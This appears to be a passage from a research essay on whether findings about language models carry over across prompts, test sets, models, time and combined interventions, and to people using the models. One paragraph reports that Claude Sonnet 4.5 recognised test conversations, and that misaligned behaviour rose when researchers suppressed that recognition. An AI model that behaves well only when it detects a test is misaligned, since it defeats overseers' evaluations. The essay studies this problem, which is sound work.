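Here $s_t^d$ is the score on test set $d$ at point $t$ in training, $s_t^{\text{train}}$ is the score on new questions from the training dataset, and $f^d$ is the fitted prediction. A positive $e_t^d$ means the model did better on $d$ than predicted from its score on the training dataset. The last step was to correlate these differences between pairs of test sets. If success on one test set is a sign that the model has learned the task, the correlation should be positive.

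The correlation was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. Neither larger models nor a different training dataset produced a clear pattern. The 2026 version adds a third model family, SmolLM, with the same result.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT's accuracy on WNLI, PAWS and another test set, ANLI, was close to 50% throughout, and the accuracy of a model that is guessing varies at random, so there is no reason to expect a stable correlation. The study also covers only one task, because few others have enough suitable test sets, and its first version included no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how often test sets disagree in general. But claims that a training method "improves generalisation" are usually based on one extra test set, which was not enough to establish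 this in the one task where researchers have checked.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Sensitivity to the prompt plausibly matters less than it used to. Lin's review reports that trivial changes to a prompt's format can move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, but that figure is a maximum rather than a typical value, and it comes from studies dating from 2024 and 2025. A stronger model might recognise that two wordings mean the same thing. Some of the apparent sensitivity may also come from scoring errors, like those in the arithmetic example and in the first round of tests by Potamitis and colleagues.

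Scoring errors cannot easily explain the results on politeness. Meincke and colleagues asked for the same answer format in the "Please" and "I order" prompts, so a scoring script would have had the same chance of finding the answer in both. Scoring errors could explain part of the drop in accuracy when the researchers removed the formatting instruction. If so, the published effect would not carry over to a study with a better script, and the remedy would be to fix the script rather than average over 25 wordings.

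The best recent data on stronger models come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family.

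The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, and they solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they had the ability to solve them all. But on average they were consistently right on only 85.8% of the families, and the best of them on 92.4%. The gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently was 8 to 20 points for these five models, and it reached 80 points across all 18 models. The strongest models are therefore far more consistent than the weakest, as the optimistic case predicts, but none of them is fully consistent.

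A drop from 97% to 86% does not by itself show that a model is sensitive to which variant it gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.97, independently of the others, four attempts all succeed with probability $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$, so independent errors alone could explain most of the drop. The variants are also different questions, not rewordings of one question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, which suggests that the remaining failures have more to do with perception than with phrasing.

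Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question for the benchmark only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure on it would look absurd to people. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't give a random sample of easy questions. These models' reliability on easy questions in general is presumably higher than 86%.

Lin concludes that training models to follow instructions reduces their sensitivity to surface features, but unevenly across tasks and levels of difficulty. The newer data fit this conclusion. If the standard deviation across wordings has fallen from 5 points to 1, a single wording with 10,000 problems now gives a standard error of 1.1 points, which previously took 25 wordings. But a researcher has to try several wordings to find out whether the standard deviation has fallen for a given model and task.

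### From the test to ordinary use

Most readers of a finding want to know what models do in ordinary use, and tests differ from ordinary use in ways that adding more wordings and questions cannot correct. A larger sample averages out random differences between prompts, but if all the prompts differ from real ones in the same direction, it only makes the estimate more precise around the wrong value.

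Tests can differ from ordinary use in temperature, a number that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word fragment. Researchers often set it to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable fragment. According to Lin, this makes answers most repeatable but may also make them least representative of how people normally run the model. Tests can also be shorter than ordinary conversations. Benchmarks mostly consist of single questions, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately used only these so that their results would reflect the model and not the software around it. Lin reports that models become less stable as a conversation gets longer, and may eventually contradict their earlier answers to the same question.

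Findings from familiar questions may also fail to carry over to other prompts. Models can give very consistent answers to well-known personality questionnaires, which appear in their training text, but Lin cites studies in which this consistency disappeared when the prompts moved away from the familiar phrasing. A researcher who sampled 25 standard questionnaires would have found the consistency in all of them and had no reason to expect it to disappear in a conversation about someone's weekend.

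A model may also respond differently because a prompt looks like a test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report released with the model, Anthropic described test conversations in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with such remarks, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. This matters most for findings about safety, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will produce consistently reassuring results, however many prompts researchers try.

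It is hard to measure how much signs of a test affect a given finding. A researcher could compare conversations in which a model mentions being tested with those in which it does not, but the two groups will differ in other ways, since artificial scenarios are more likely to prompt the remark. A model can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Prompts taken from real conversations avoid many of these signs, and researchers know what population they come from. But these prompts seldom contain the rare and dangerous situations that researchers write artificial tests to study.

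## Whether a finding carries over to other and later models

A researcher can test whether a result depends on a prompt's wording by writing 25 more wordings. To test whether it depends on the model, the researcher would need more models. Finding 25 more is harder than writing 25 prompts, and defining the population they would be a sample of is harder still.

### Models as a sample

Pollsters can draw a random sample of voters because they have a list of voters. There is no such list for language models, and no agreement on what it should include. The population could be every released model, in which case a small open model that almost nobody runs counts as much as ChatGPT. It could also be the models people use today, weighted by use, or all the models that someone could build with current methods.

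Even a study of every released model would leave out most possible ones. Trott points out that developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes, and rarely to cover the range of possible models. Developers also borrow data and methods from one another, so two models may be less independent than they look.

The formula for the uncertainty of an average effect therefore needs another term, for the $M$ models in the study:

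$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}$$

Suppose the effect of the checking instruction has a standard deviation of 5 points across models, as it did across wordings. With two models, 25 wordings and 10,000 problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{12.5 + 1 + 0.25} \approx 3.7$ points. An analysis that ignores the variation between models gives 1.1 points. Even 3.7 is too low, because the formula assumes that the researcher drew the models independently and at random.

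### What two models could have in common

A researcher who claims that a result holds in a second model has to know what would count as the same result. This is least obvious in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Researchers in this field often examine attention heads. A model has many of these components, arranged in layers, and each controls how much information the model takes from each earlier word fragment as it processes the current one.

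Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper which reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model link adjectives to their nouns. There is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this in another model, even one that differs only in its starting parameters, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five other ways in which the two models might correspond:

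| Correspondence | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component in each does the same job, wherever it is |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | The component is at a similar depth, for example in the middle layers |
| Relational | The component works with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | The component's parameters lie in a similar region of the space of possible values |

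Trott considers only the functional correspondence necessary, but each of the other correspondences makes it more plausible that two components are alike. The best-known candidates are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word fragment and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always paired with a head that tracks the preceding fragment.

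Trott tested the developmental and positional correspondences on even simpler attention heads, those that attend to the immediately preceding fragment. The test used Pythia, a family of open models that includes several versions of each size, trained on the same data from different random seeds. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 16 checkpoints saved during the training of each model. Every checkpoint processed the same English stories. A head's score on a sentence was the share of its attention directed to the preceding fragment, averaged over every fragment after the first.

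Strong heads of this kind emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion word fragments, in all four model sizes. A single curve that used only the training step explained 95% of the variance in the models' highest scores ($R^2 = 0.95$). This slightly overstates how regular the timing was, because every model starts without such heads and ends with them, so any curve that rises at about the right time will fit well. But the rise began at close to the same step in all four sizes, given that training lasted 143,000 steps. As model size increased, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

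The position of the heads was much less regular. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but the positional results changed when Trott measured attention differently, while the developmental results did not.

Trott intended this to be an easy test. The models had the same training data and closely related designs, so if nothing had carried over, there would have been little hope for less similar models. Trott identified the heads by where they direct attention and did not check what they contribute to the output, so the test does not show whether they have the same function in each model. The result does show that one part of a finding can carry over while another does not. This also applies to findings about behaviour, since a second model may show an effect in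 the same direction but of a different size, or only on some tasks.

### One finding on 41 models

In 2023, Trott and colleagues gave a test of reasoning about beliefs to one closed GPT-3 model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 41 open models from five families.

The test is the false belief task, which psychologists have long used with children. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage, and while he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge. The story ends with an unfinished sentence about where David thinks the wine is. In another version David is there when she moves it. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two places:

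$$\log P(\text{garage}) - \log P(\text{fridge})$$

This number should be higher when David has not seen the move. The full set had 12 stories, each in 16 versions, and 613 people had completed the same task for the original study.

Part of the original finding held. In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the probabilities depended significantly on what the character knew, always in the right direction. As in 2023, no model's probabilities fully accounted for the human answers. The best model chose the right place 74.5% of the time, about the same as the GPT-3 model, compared with 82.7% for people.

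The other 27 models showed no significant effect, and average accuracy across the sample was only 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Trott and colleagues tested whether the number of parameters, the amount of training data and training to follow instructions predicted a model's accuracy. Together these explained 44% of the variance, but only the number of parameters was a significant predictor. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher on average.

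The 34% share is a poor guide to language models in general, because it depends on how many small models the researchers included, and some of theirs had well under a billion parameters. They also tested seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found a significant effect in all of them. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the correction for multiple tests is stricter with 41 models than with seven. The 14 models with a significant effect in the main sample had likelihood ratios of at least 11.9, while the paper reports only that the larger models' ratios exceeded 6.

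Scores also did not keep rising with model size as the trend suggests. Models with 13 billion parameters got the best score in the study, and the larger models scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. The study did not include the strongest closed models, and Trott and colleagues think it plausible that these models would do better.

Testing many models also gave a better comparison with people on a smaller point. People were more likely to name the object's original place when the sentence described where the character "thinks" the object is than when it described where the character "looks for" it. The average model had the same bias, but in individual models it ranged from far stronger than in people to slightly reversed. A study of one model could have found almost any effect in that range, whereas testing 41 showed that the human effect was close to the middle.

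### Differences that a correction can remove

When two models rate the same items differently, one may tend to give higher ratings to everything. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting a constant, and a finding about which items get the highest ratings will carry over. If the difference between the models varies from item to item, subtracting a constant won't remove it.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these two kinds of difference. They asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, how concrete or how masculine each word is, and collected 74.9 million ratings. They then split each rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on repetition $k$ into parts:

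$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the effect of the word shared across models, $\beta_j$ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is the model's consistent deviation on that particular word, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is random variation between repetitions.

Agreement between the models about words accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and differences between models over particular words accounted for 16.9% on average. The rest came from general tendencies and random variation. Differences over particular words accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in how positive a word is, but 34.0% in whether it seems masculine or feminine. A result about positive and negative words from one of these models is therefore a better guide to the others than a result about gender.

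Each model's deviations were partly systematic. Kriegmair and Wulff could predict a model's deviations on one scale better from its own deviations on the other 13 than from another model's deviations. But each scale had only one prompt, so some of these deviations may be specific to that prompt's wording. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences between models persist when the words appear in context, and whether they affect what a model does outside rating tasks.

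### Methods that help weaker models

Many findings about prompts and other techniques come from models that were weak at the task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* found that methods that substantially improved weaker models often did nothing for better ones. According to the research group's summary, UVA SRG's *TMLR*, the study compared six methods, including step-by-step reasoning, taking the majority of several answers, and having copies of a model debate. Every method lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark, but all six helped on average on two benchmarks, one of them school arithmetic.

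Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar pattern with techniques that change how the software chooses each word fragment. Earlier studies had reported gains of 10 to 30 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Most of those gains came from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. One technique, DoLa, favours word fragments that become more probable in a model's later layers. It had added 12 points to the score of a base model that started at about 25%. Sun tried seven versions of DoLa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which starts at about 61%, and all seven scored slightly below the unmodified model. Sun had to rewrite the software for the newer model, so the new code could account for some of the difference.

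A model that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve, which partly explains why it gains fewer points. Comparing the share of errors removed adjusts for this. In Sun's tests, step-by-step reasoning added 16 points to a score of 63% and 2 points to a score of 90%. It removed 43% of the errors in the first case ($16/37$) and 20% in the second ($2/10$), so it helped the stronger model less on this measure too.

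However, a model's strength does not reliably predict whether a finding will carry over to it. Self-critique, in which a model reviews its first answer and writes a new one, helped the largest model most, adding 13 points for a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 3 for one with 8 billion and 6 for one with 1 billion. Two models of similar size and strength can also respond very differently. On HaluEval, a benchmark of factual questions, Llama-3-8B started at 36.6% and Qwen2.5-7B at 39.0%, but self-critique added 0.4 points for Llama and 30.5 for Qwen.

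### How often leading models guess

The best current models differ just as much in what they do when they don't know an answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from academic and industry sources. One of its measures is the hallucination rate, the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer and does not admit that it doesn't know:

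$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions without an attempted answer}}$$

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. This result could easily be mistaken for a general fact about language models, but a year later Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% correct answers, and therefore at most 21% wrong.

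In autumn 2026, the hallucination rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had the highest, which Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...". Capability does not explain the range, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, while the much smaller LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. Developers may have differed in whether they rewarded a model for admitting ignorance, but the rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

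A model that guesses less often when it doesn't know the answer can still make more mistakes overall. For example, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 30% of the rest gets 24% of all questions wrong, while one that knows 75% and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gets about 15% wrong. Someone who wants to apply a finding about "hallucination" to another model therefore has to know which of these two rates the study measured, as well as which model it tested.

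### Findings about superseded models

By the time a study appears, its readers have often moved on to newer models. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with one another or with some standard. The median time between the release of the newest model in a study and the study's publication was 474 days, or almost 16 months.

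Gabashvili then checked whether the developer had already released a successor. Of the publications for which a successor could be identified, 91.1% had appeared after its release. The share rose from 68.9% in 2023 to 97.0% in 2026, even though the median age of the models fell from 557 to 531 days in the last year.

Faster peer review would remove only part of the delay. Among journal articles with known submission dates, the median model was 299 days old when the journal received the article, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after the release of a successor to the model they studied, 80.6% were also submitted after that release. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, covered newer models, with a median age of 218 days.

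These numbers describe a sample of the literature, about three-quarters of it on health. Successors are defined broadly, to include both updates within the same family and other later models from the same company, so the rising share partly reflects how often companies release models.

Gabashvili stresses that the release of a new model does not make a finding about its predecessor false. Nor does it show that the new model does better on the task or that the company has withdrawn the old one. A 2024 study of how GPT-4 reads medical scans may still be right about GPT-4, but someone has to check whether the model a doctor uses today reads them the same way. Gabashvili also warns against treating a model's newness as a measure of quality, which could discourage replication and the deliberate study of older models.

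Researchers also use each model for a shorter time than before. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and counted only papers that used the model to produce a scientific result. Use of a typical model rises after its release, peaks and then declines. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as how long its use stays above half its peak. For each later release year, the time to the peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after a year and a half.

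The estimates for recent models are the least certain. Trišović fitted a curve with three free parameters to yearly counts that ran to the end of 2025, so a model released in 2023 had only three counts, too few to test how well the curve fit. Trišović also left out models whose use was still rising, because they had no observed peak, and this could make recent lifespans look shorter. But there were few such models, and the trend weakened only modestly when Trišović restricted the analysis to models with a longer record.

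One response is to repeat each test whenever a new model comes out. This is practical for a benchmark that runs overnight, but much less so for a trial in which doctors work with a model for six months. Trott considers a similar objection about inner workings, that nobody would need to generalise from old models if software could map every new one automatically. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of the maps. A more practical reason to generalise about behaviour is that people who must decide now whether to rely on next year's model cannot test it yet.

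### Old questions and the same model

A study's findings can also become outdated because its test questions do, even if the model never changes. If a hospital tests a fixed version of an open model on patient records from 2019, the score may poorly predict how the model handles this year's records, which mention new drugs and follow new conventions.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this kind of ageing. They tested 19 open models on 12 datasets whose items carry dates, including medical papers, patents, court decisions and reports of software flaws. For each model they calculated a separate score for every year of material. They then used the score from year $t - \Delta$ to predict the same model's score in year $t$, and recorded the error:

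$$\left| \text{score}_t - \text{score}_{t-\Delta} \right|$$

The errors grew steadily as the gap increased from one year to eight, and large errors became especially common. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the error in predicting the next month's score was more than twice as large when the earlier score was twelve months old as when it was one month old.

Most benchmarks combine questions from many years into one average. Thomas and colleagues compared this average with the score on only the most recent year's questions. The recent score predicted the next year's result with an average error about one-third smaller, although it used far fewer questions. Forecasting methods that accounted for time also roughly halved how often someone choosing between models would pick one more than two points worse than the best.

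Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent items in a test of predicting scientific citations, but better on newer ones in a test based on news articles. A lack of information about recent events cannot explain both results. Changes in written language are probably part of the cause. When Thomas and colleagues trained small models on web text from a single year each, the models predicted text from nearby years better than text from distant ones, and did worst on text from after their training year.

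A researcher can test whether a result about GPT-4 holds for its successor by giving both models the same questions. Testing whether the result still holds for GPT-4 on today's material means giving GPT-4 new questions. Many updates of earlier work change the model and the questions at once, so researchers cannot tell which change caused a difference in the results.

Findings about the effect of a change may stay accurate for longer than scores do. If newer questions are harder both with and without the checking instruction, $y(s+a)$ and $y(s)$ fall together and the difference between them may barely change. Thomas and colleagues found something similar when they compared models. The most recent month's score predicted the next month's better than the long-run average did, but it was no better for choosing the best model, because much of the error it removed was common to all the models.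 But they did not test the effects of prompts, and an instruction that helps only on hard questions would have a larger effect as the questions became harder.

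## Whether separate effects add up when they occur together

Findings that hold up across repeated tests, new wordings and new models can still mislead someone who uses several of them at once. The company that plans to put three ingredients in one prompt would naturally predict their combined effect by adding up the effects measured in separate studies.

### Sums and interactions

Effects are additive if two changes together do exactly what the sum of their separate effects predicts. Suppose a model scores 60% with a plain prompt, 70% with change A and 65% with change B. Additivity predicts 75% with both. If the model actually scores 63%, the two changes together add 3 points instead of 15, and the interaction is −12 points:

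$$I_{ab} = y_{ab} - y_a - y_b + y_0 = 63 - 70 - 65 + 60 = -12$$

Adding change B to the plain prompt raises the score, but adding it to a prompt that already includes A lowers the score by 7 points, which a study of B alone could not have shown.

Some interactions depend on the scale. Suppose A and B each halve a model's errors, from 40% to 20%, and together they reduce them to 10%. In percentage points the interaction is −10, because adding the two 20-point gains to the original score of 60% gives 100%, and the model scores 90%. But each change halves the errors whether or not the other is present, so halving the original error rate twice gives the correct 10%. The −12 interaction in the first example would not disappear on any scale, because B raises the score without A and lowers it with A.

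John Stuart Mill drew a similar distinction in *A System of Logic* (1843), between causes whose effects add up and causes whose effects don't. Anyone who knows how two forces would each push an object alone can add them to calculate their combined effect. But nobody could work out the properties of water by adding up those of hydrogen and oxygen. Mill thought that in such cases we have to observe the combination itself.

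Many interactions in language models probably fall between these two cases. In the earlier example, checking and worked examples fixed the same problem, so their joint effect was not the sum of their separate effects. Someone could have predicted the joint effect, but only by knowing why the two methods worked and not just how much each helped on its own.

### What ten separate studies leave out

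Ten yes-or-no features of a setting give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings and $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs of features that might interact. Suppose ten research groups each change one feature of the same baseline. Together they test 11 settings and measure none of the 45 interactions, because no setting contains two changes. We usually learn even less from real studies, because they seldom share a baseline.

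If the effects are additive, those 11 settings are enough to predict the other 1,013. Statisticians call this assumption the additive model. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials that test several treatments at once, contrasts it with the maximal model, which includes every interaction. With ten features, the maximal model has 1,024 numbers to estimate, so researchers would have to test every setting.

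Interactions too small to matter between two changes can add up when many changes occur together. Ten changes to a prompt form 45 pairs. If each pair's interaction lowered the score by 1 point, a prompt with all ten changes would score 45 points below the forecast obtained by adding their separate effects. If the interactions instead varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, they would mostly cancel, and the forecast would typically be wrong by about $\sqrt{45} \approx 7$ points.

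### Three requirements in one prompt

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested a case much like the company's. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems and tested all 27 combinations of three parts of the prompt, each with three options. The prompt asked for the answer in JSON or XML, two common data formats, or in no specified format. It described the model as a developer, as an expert developer or not at all. It asked for care, described an emergency in which someone might lose their job, or did neither.

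GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt. When added separately, the JSON requirement raised this score by 5.5 points, the request for care raised it by 8.5 and the expert description lowered it by 2.4. Adding these effects together gives a forecast of 85.4% for all three, but the model scored 73.2%, slightly less than with the plain prompt. All eight combinations of three requirements scored below their forecasts, by 7.6 points on average. GPT-4o scored 4.2 points below forecast on average, while the newer GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 1.7 and 1.3 points above.

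The forecasts depend heavily on the score for the plain prompt. If $y_f$, $y_p$ and $y_u$ are the scores with only the format, the persona or the urgency added, the forecast for all three is

$$\hat{y} = y_f + y_p + y_u - 2y_0$$

Any error in $y_0$ is therefore doubled in all eight forecasts. If the plain prompt's score for GPT-4o-mini was 3.8 points too low, about six problems out of 164, the average shortfall disappears. Jadhav and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they cannot rule this out.

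The results for o3-mini, the reasoning model Jadhav and colleagues tested, give some reason to doubt the scores measured with the plain prompt. The model scored 59.8% with that prompt and at least 77% with every other. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model reasons before it answers, but a script that failed to find the code in some free-form answers would produce the same pattern.

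The paper also suggests XML as the safer format, because on GPT-4o-mini the combinations with JSON fell short of their forecasts by 10.7 points and those with XML by only 4.6. The plain prompt's score cannot explain this difference, since it affects both forecasts equally. But the pattern reversed on GPT-4o, where the average shortfall was 1.1 points with JSON and 7.3 with XML. A developer who chose XML for GPT-4o based on the GPT-4o-mini results would therefore have chosen the worse format by this measure.

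### Editing, compressing and unlearning

Interactions can also arise when developers change the model itself. Knowledge editing alters a model's answers to particular factual questions. Compression shrinks the model by pruning, which sets some parameters to zero, or by quantization, which stores parameters less precisely. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge, for example about biological weapons. Researchers have mostly developed these methods separately, but a company may need all three for the same model.

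In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested three methods of editing language models, four of compression and three of unlearning. They applied these methods one after another in 417 combinations, mostly to the open model Llama 3 8B. For each pair of methods from different categories, they measured the results of applying both in one order, then started again with the order reversed.

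Edit success measured how closely the model's answers matched the new facts, over ten batches of 50 edits. The unlearning test used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and hacking, on which a model that had forgotten all of this material would score 25% by guessing. Every model was also tested on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge.

Two further measures describe how well a pair of methods combines. Let $\kappa_{12}$ and $\kappa_{21}$ be the scores on one of the tests after the two possible orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

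$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(\kappa_{12}, \kappa_{21})$$

$$\text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{12} - \kappa_{21}|$$

Order-free error is the error that remains when two interventions are applied in the better order. The text of the preprint *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) describes using the better of the two scores, but its formula takes the worse. The numbers in its tables match the text.

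The table below shows edit success when Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined each editing method with Wanda or GPTQ. Wanda pruned 25% of the parameters, and GPTQ reduced each parameter from 16 bits to about 4. Of the editing methods, fine-tuning trains the model further on the new facts, LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, and MEMIT calculates changes to a few layers.

| Editing | Compression | Edit first | Compress first | Order-free error | Order sensitivity |
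|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Wanda | 96% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| LoRA | Wanda | 87% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| MEMIT | Wanda | 70% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 79% | 43% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | GPTQ | 58% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| MEMIT | GPTQ | 84% | 81% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Edits survived better when pruning came first, but with GPTQ it was better to edit first. This may be because the researchers had to decompress some compressed models before editing them, and then compress them again.

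The formula for an interaction works only if two changes have the same joint effect in either order. Edit success was 89% with MEMIT alone and 2% without any edits, whether or not the model was pruned with Wanda. With both methods, it was 70% when editing came first and 95% when pruning came first. The interaction is therefore $70 - 89 - 2 + 2 = -19$ points if editing comes first and $95 - 89 - 2 + 2 = +6$ points if pruning comes first.

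The −19 may be partly due to chance. Edit success was higher, at 85%, when the researchers pruned 35% of the parameters after editing instead of 25%, and there is no obvious reason why removing more of the model should do less damage. Applying an unlearning method after editing with MEMIT and pruning with Wanda also seemed to undo the harm. Edit success was then 99.5%, although unlearning has no obvious way to restore lost edits.

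The large difference between the two orders did not carry over to other models either. It was about 5 points in the version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions, and at most 1 point in Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, two models of similar size. The order of MEMIT and AWQ, another quantization method, made a difference of 1 point in Llama and 11 in Mistral. Interactions therefore also depend on the setting, so measuring one in a single model does not establish how the same methods will combine in another.

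How well unlearning and editing combined depended on the unlearning method. With gradient difference, the success of edits made by fine-tuning was 99% or 32%, depending on whether the editing or the unlearning came first. With RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous topics, the order changed edit success by at most 1 point for all three editing methods. RMU and the editing method MEMIT combined well even when both altered the same layers.

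Most of these problems would not have shown up in general test scores. Applying MEMIT and Wanda in either order gave almost the same MMLU score (58.9% and 59.2%), but edit success differed by 24 points between the two orders.

### Rules about order

Later studies have looked for patterns in how such changes combine. In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose that compression works better when the less damaging method comes first. The advantage of this order should grow with the difference between the scores after each method alone. If they are right, the separate effects indicate which order to use, but not the score after both methods.

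Experiments by Kim and colleagues on language and vision models support the rule. Their proof assumes that errors in one layer do not affect errors in another, so it leaves out one way the two methods might interact. An earlier theoretical study concluded that pruning should always come before quantization. Kim and colleagues argue that this holds only for the methods that study examined, and that the best order depends on how strongly each method compresses the model.

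*A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) compared all six orders of applying pruning, quantization and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. The compressed models were all the same size, but the three orders that put quantization before pruning led to perplexity 5 to 15 times higher than the successful orders did. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

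Whether an edit survives also depends on later changes to the model. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on an edited fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% after four more edits. But *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that further training on unrelated data removed some edits, and that training all the parameters removed many more than LoRA did. Some edits that had failed began to work after the extra training. Anyone who calls edits "robust" therefore has to specify which later changes they survived.

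### Knowing both facts

Tests of separate skills can also fail to predict how a model does on a task that needs them together. A model may correctly answer who wrote a novel and where that writer was born, but fail when asked where the novel's author was born. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that these failures varied a good deal between subjects and settings in later studies.

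Occasional mistakes about single facts cannot explain a large gap between a model's accuracy on those facts and its accuracy on questions that combine two of them. If a model gets 97% of single facts right and its errors are independent, it should know both facts for $0.97^2 \approx 94\%$ of two-step questions. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained a model on artificial biographies that included people's friends and enemies. The model answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but almost none of the questions that needed two.

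The researchers then added text, in nine formats, that combined facts about some of the people. The model learned to answer new two-step questions about those people, but this ability did not carry over to the others.

The result shows that a model can score almost perfectly on the separate parts and still fail almost completely when they are combined. However, the combined questions required an immediate answer. A model that can write out its reasoning can name the author first and then look for the birthplace, which turns one hard question into two easy ones. The result therefore does not show how well today's leading models answer such questions when they can reason first.

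A wrong answer to a question that combines several facts is evidence of a gap between knowing facts and combining them only if the model knows each fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore counts a wrong answer only after the model has passed tests on the individual facts and on the sub-questions that make up the full question. It also describes an earlier explanation, that models hold both facts but process the second too late. Information passes through a model's layers in a fixed order, so a model asked where a book's author was born may identify the author only after passing the layers that could supply the birthplace. On this explanation, answering the full question also depends on timing, which tests of the individual facts do not measure.

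### A model and the person using it

For most users, the combination that matters is a person working with a model. Bean, Mahdi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, described in Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). Participants read medical scenarios, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual resources, such as a search engine.

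On their own, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

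In a test of the model alone, someone has already picked out the relevant details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors do this when they ask patients about their symptoms and history. It cites an older study in which doctors had already reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and asking these questions.

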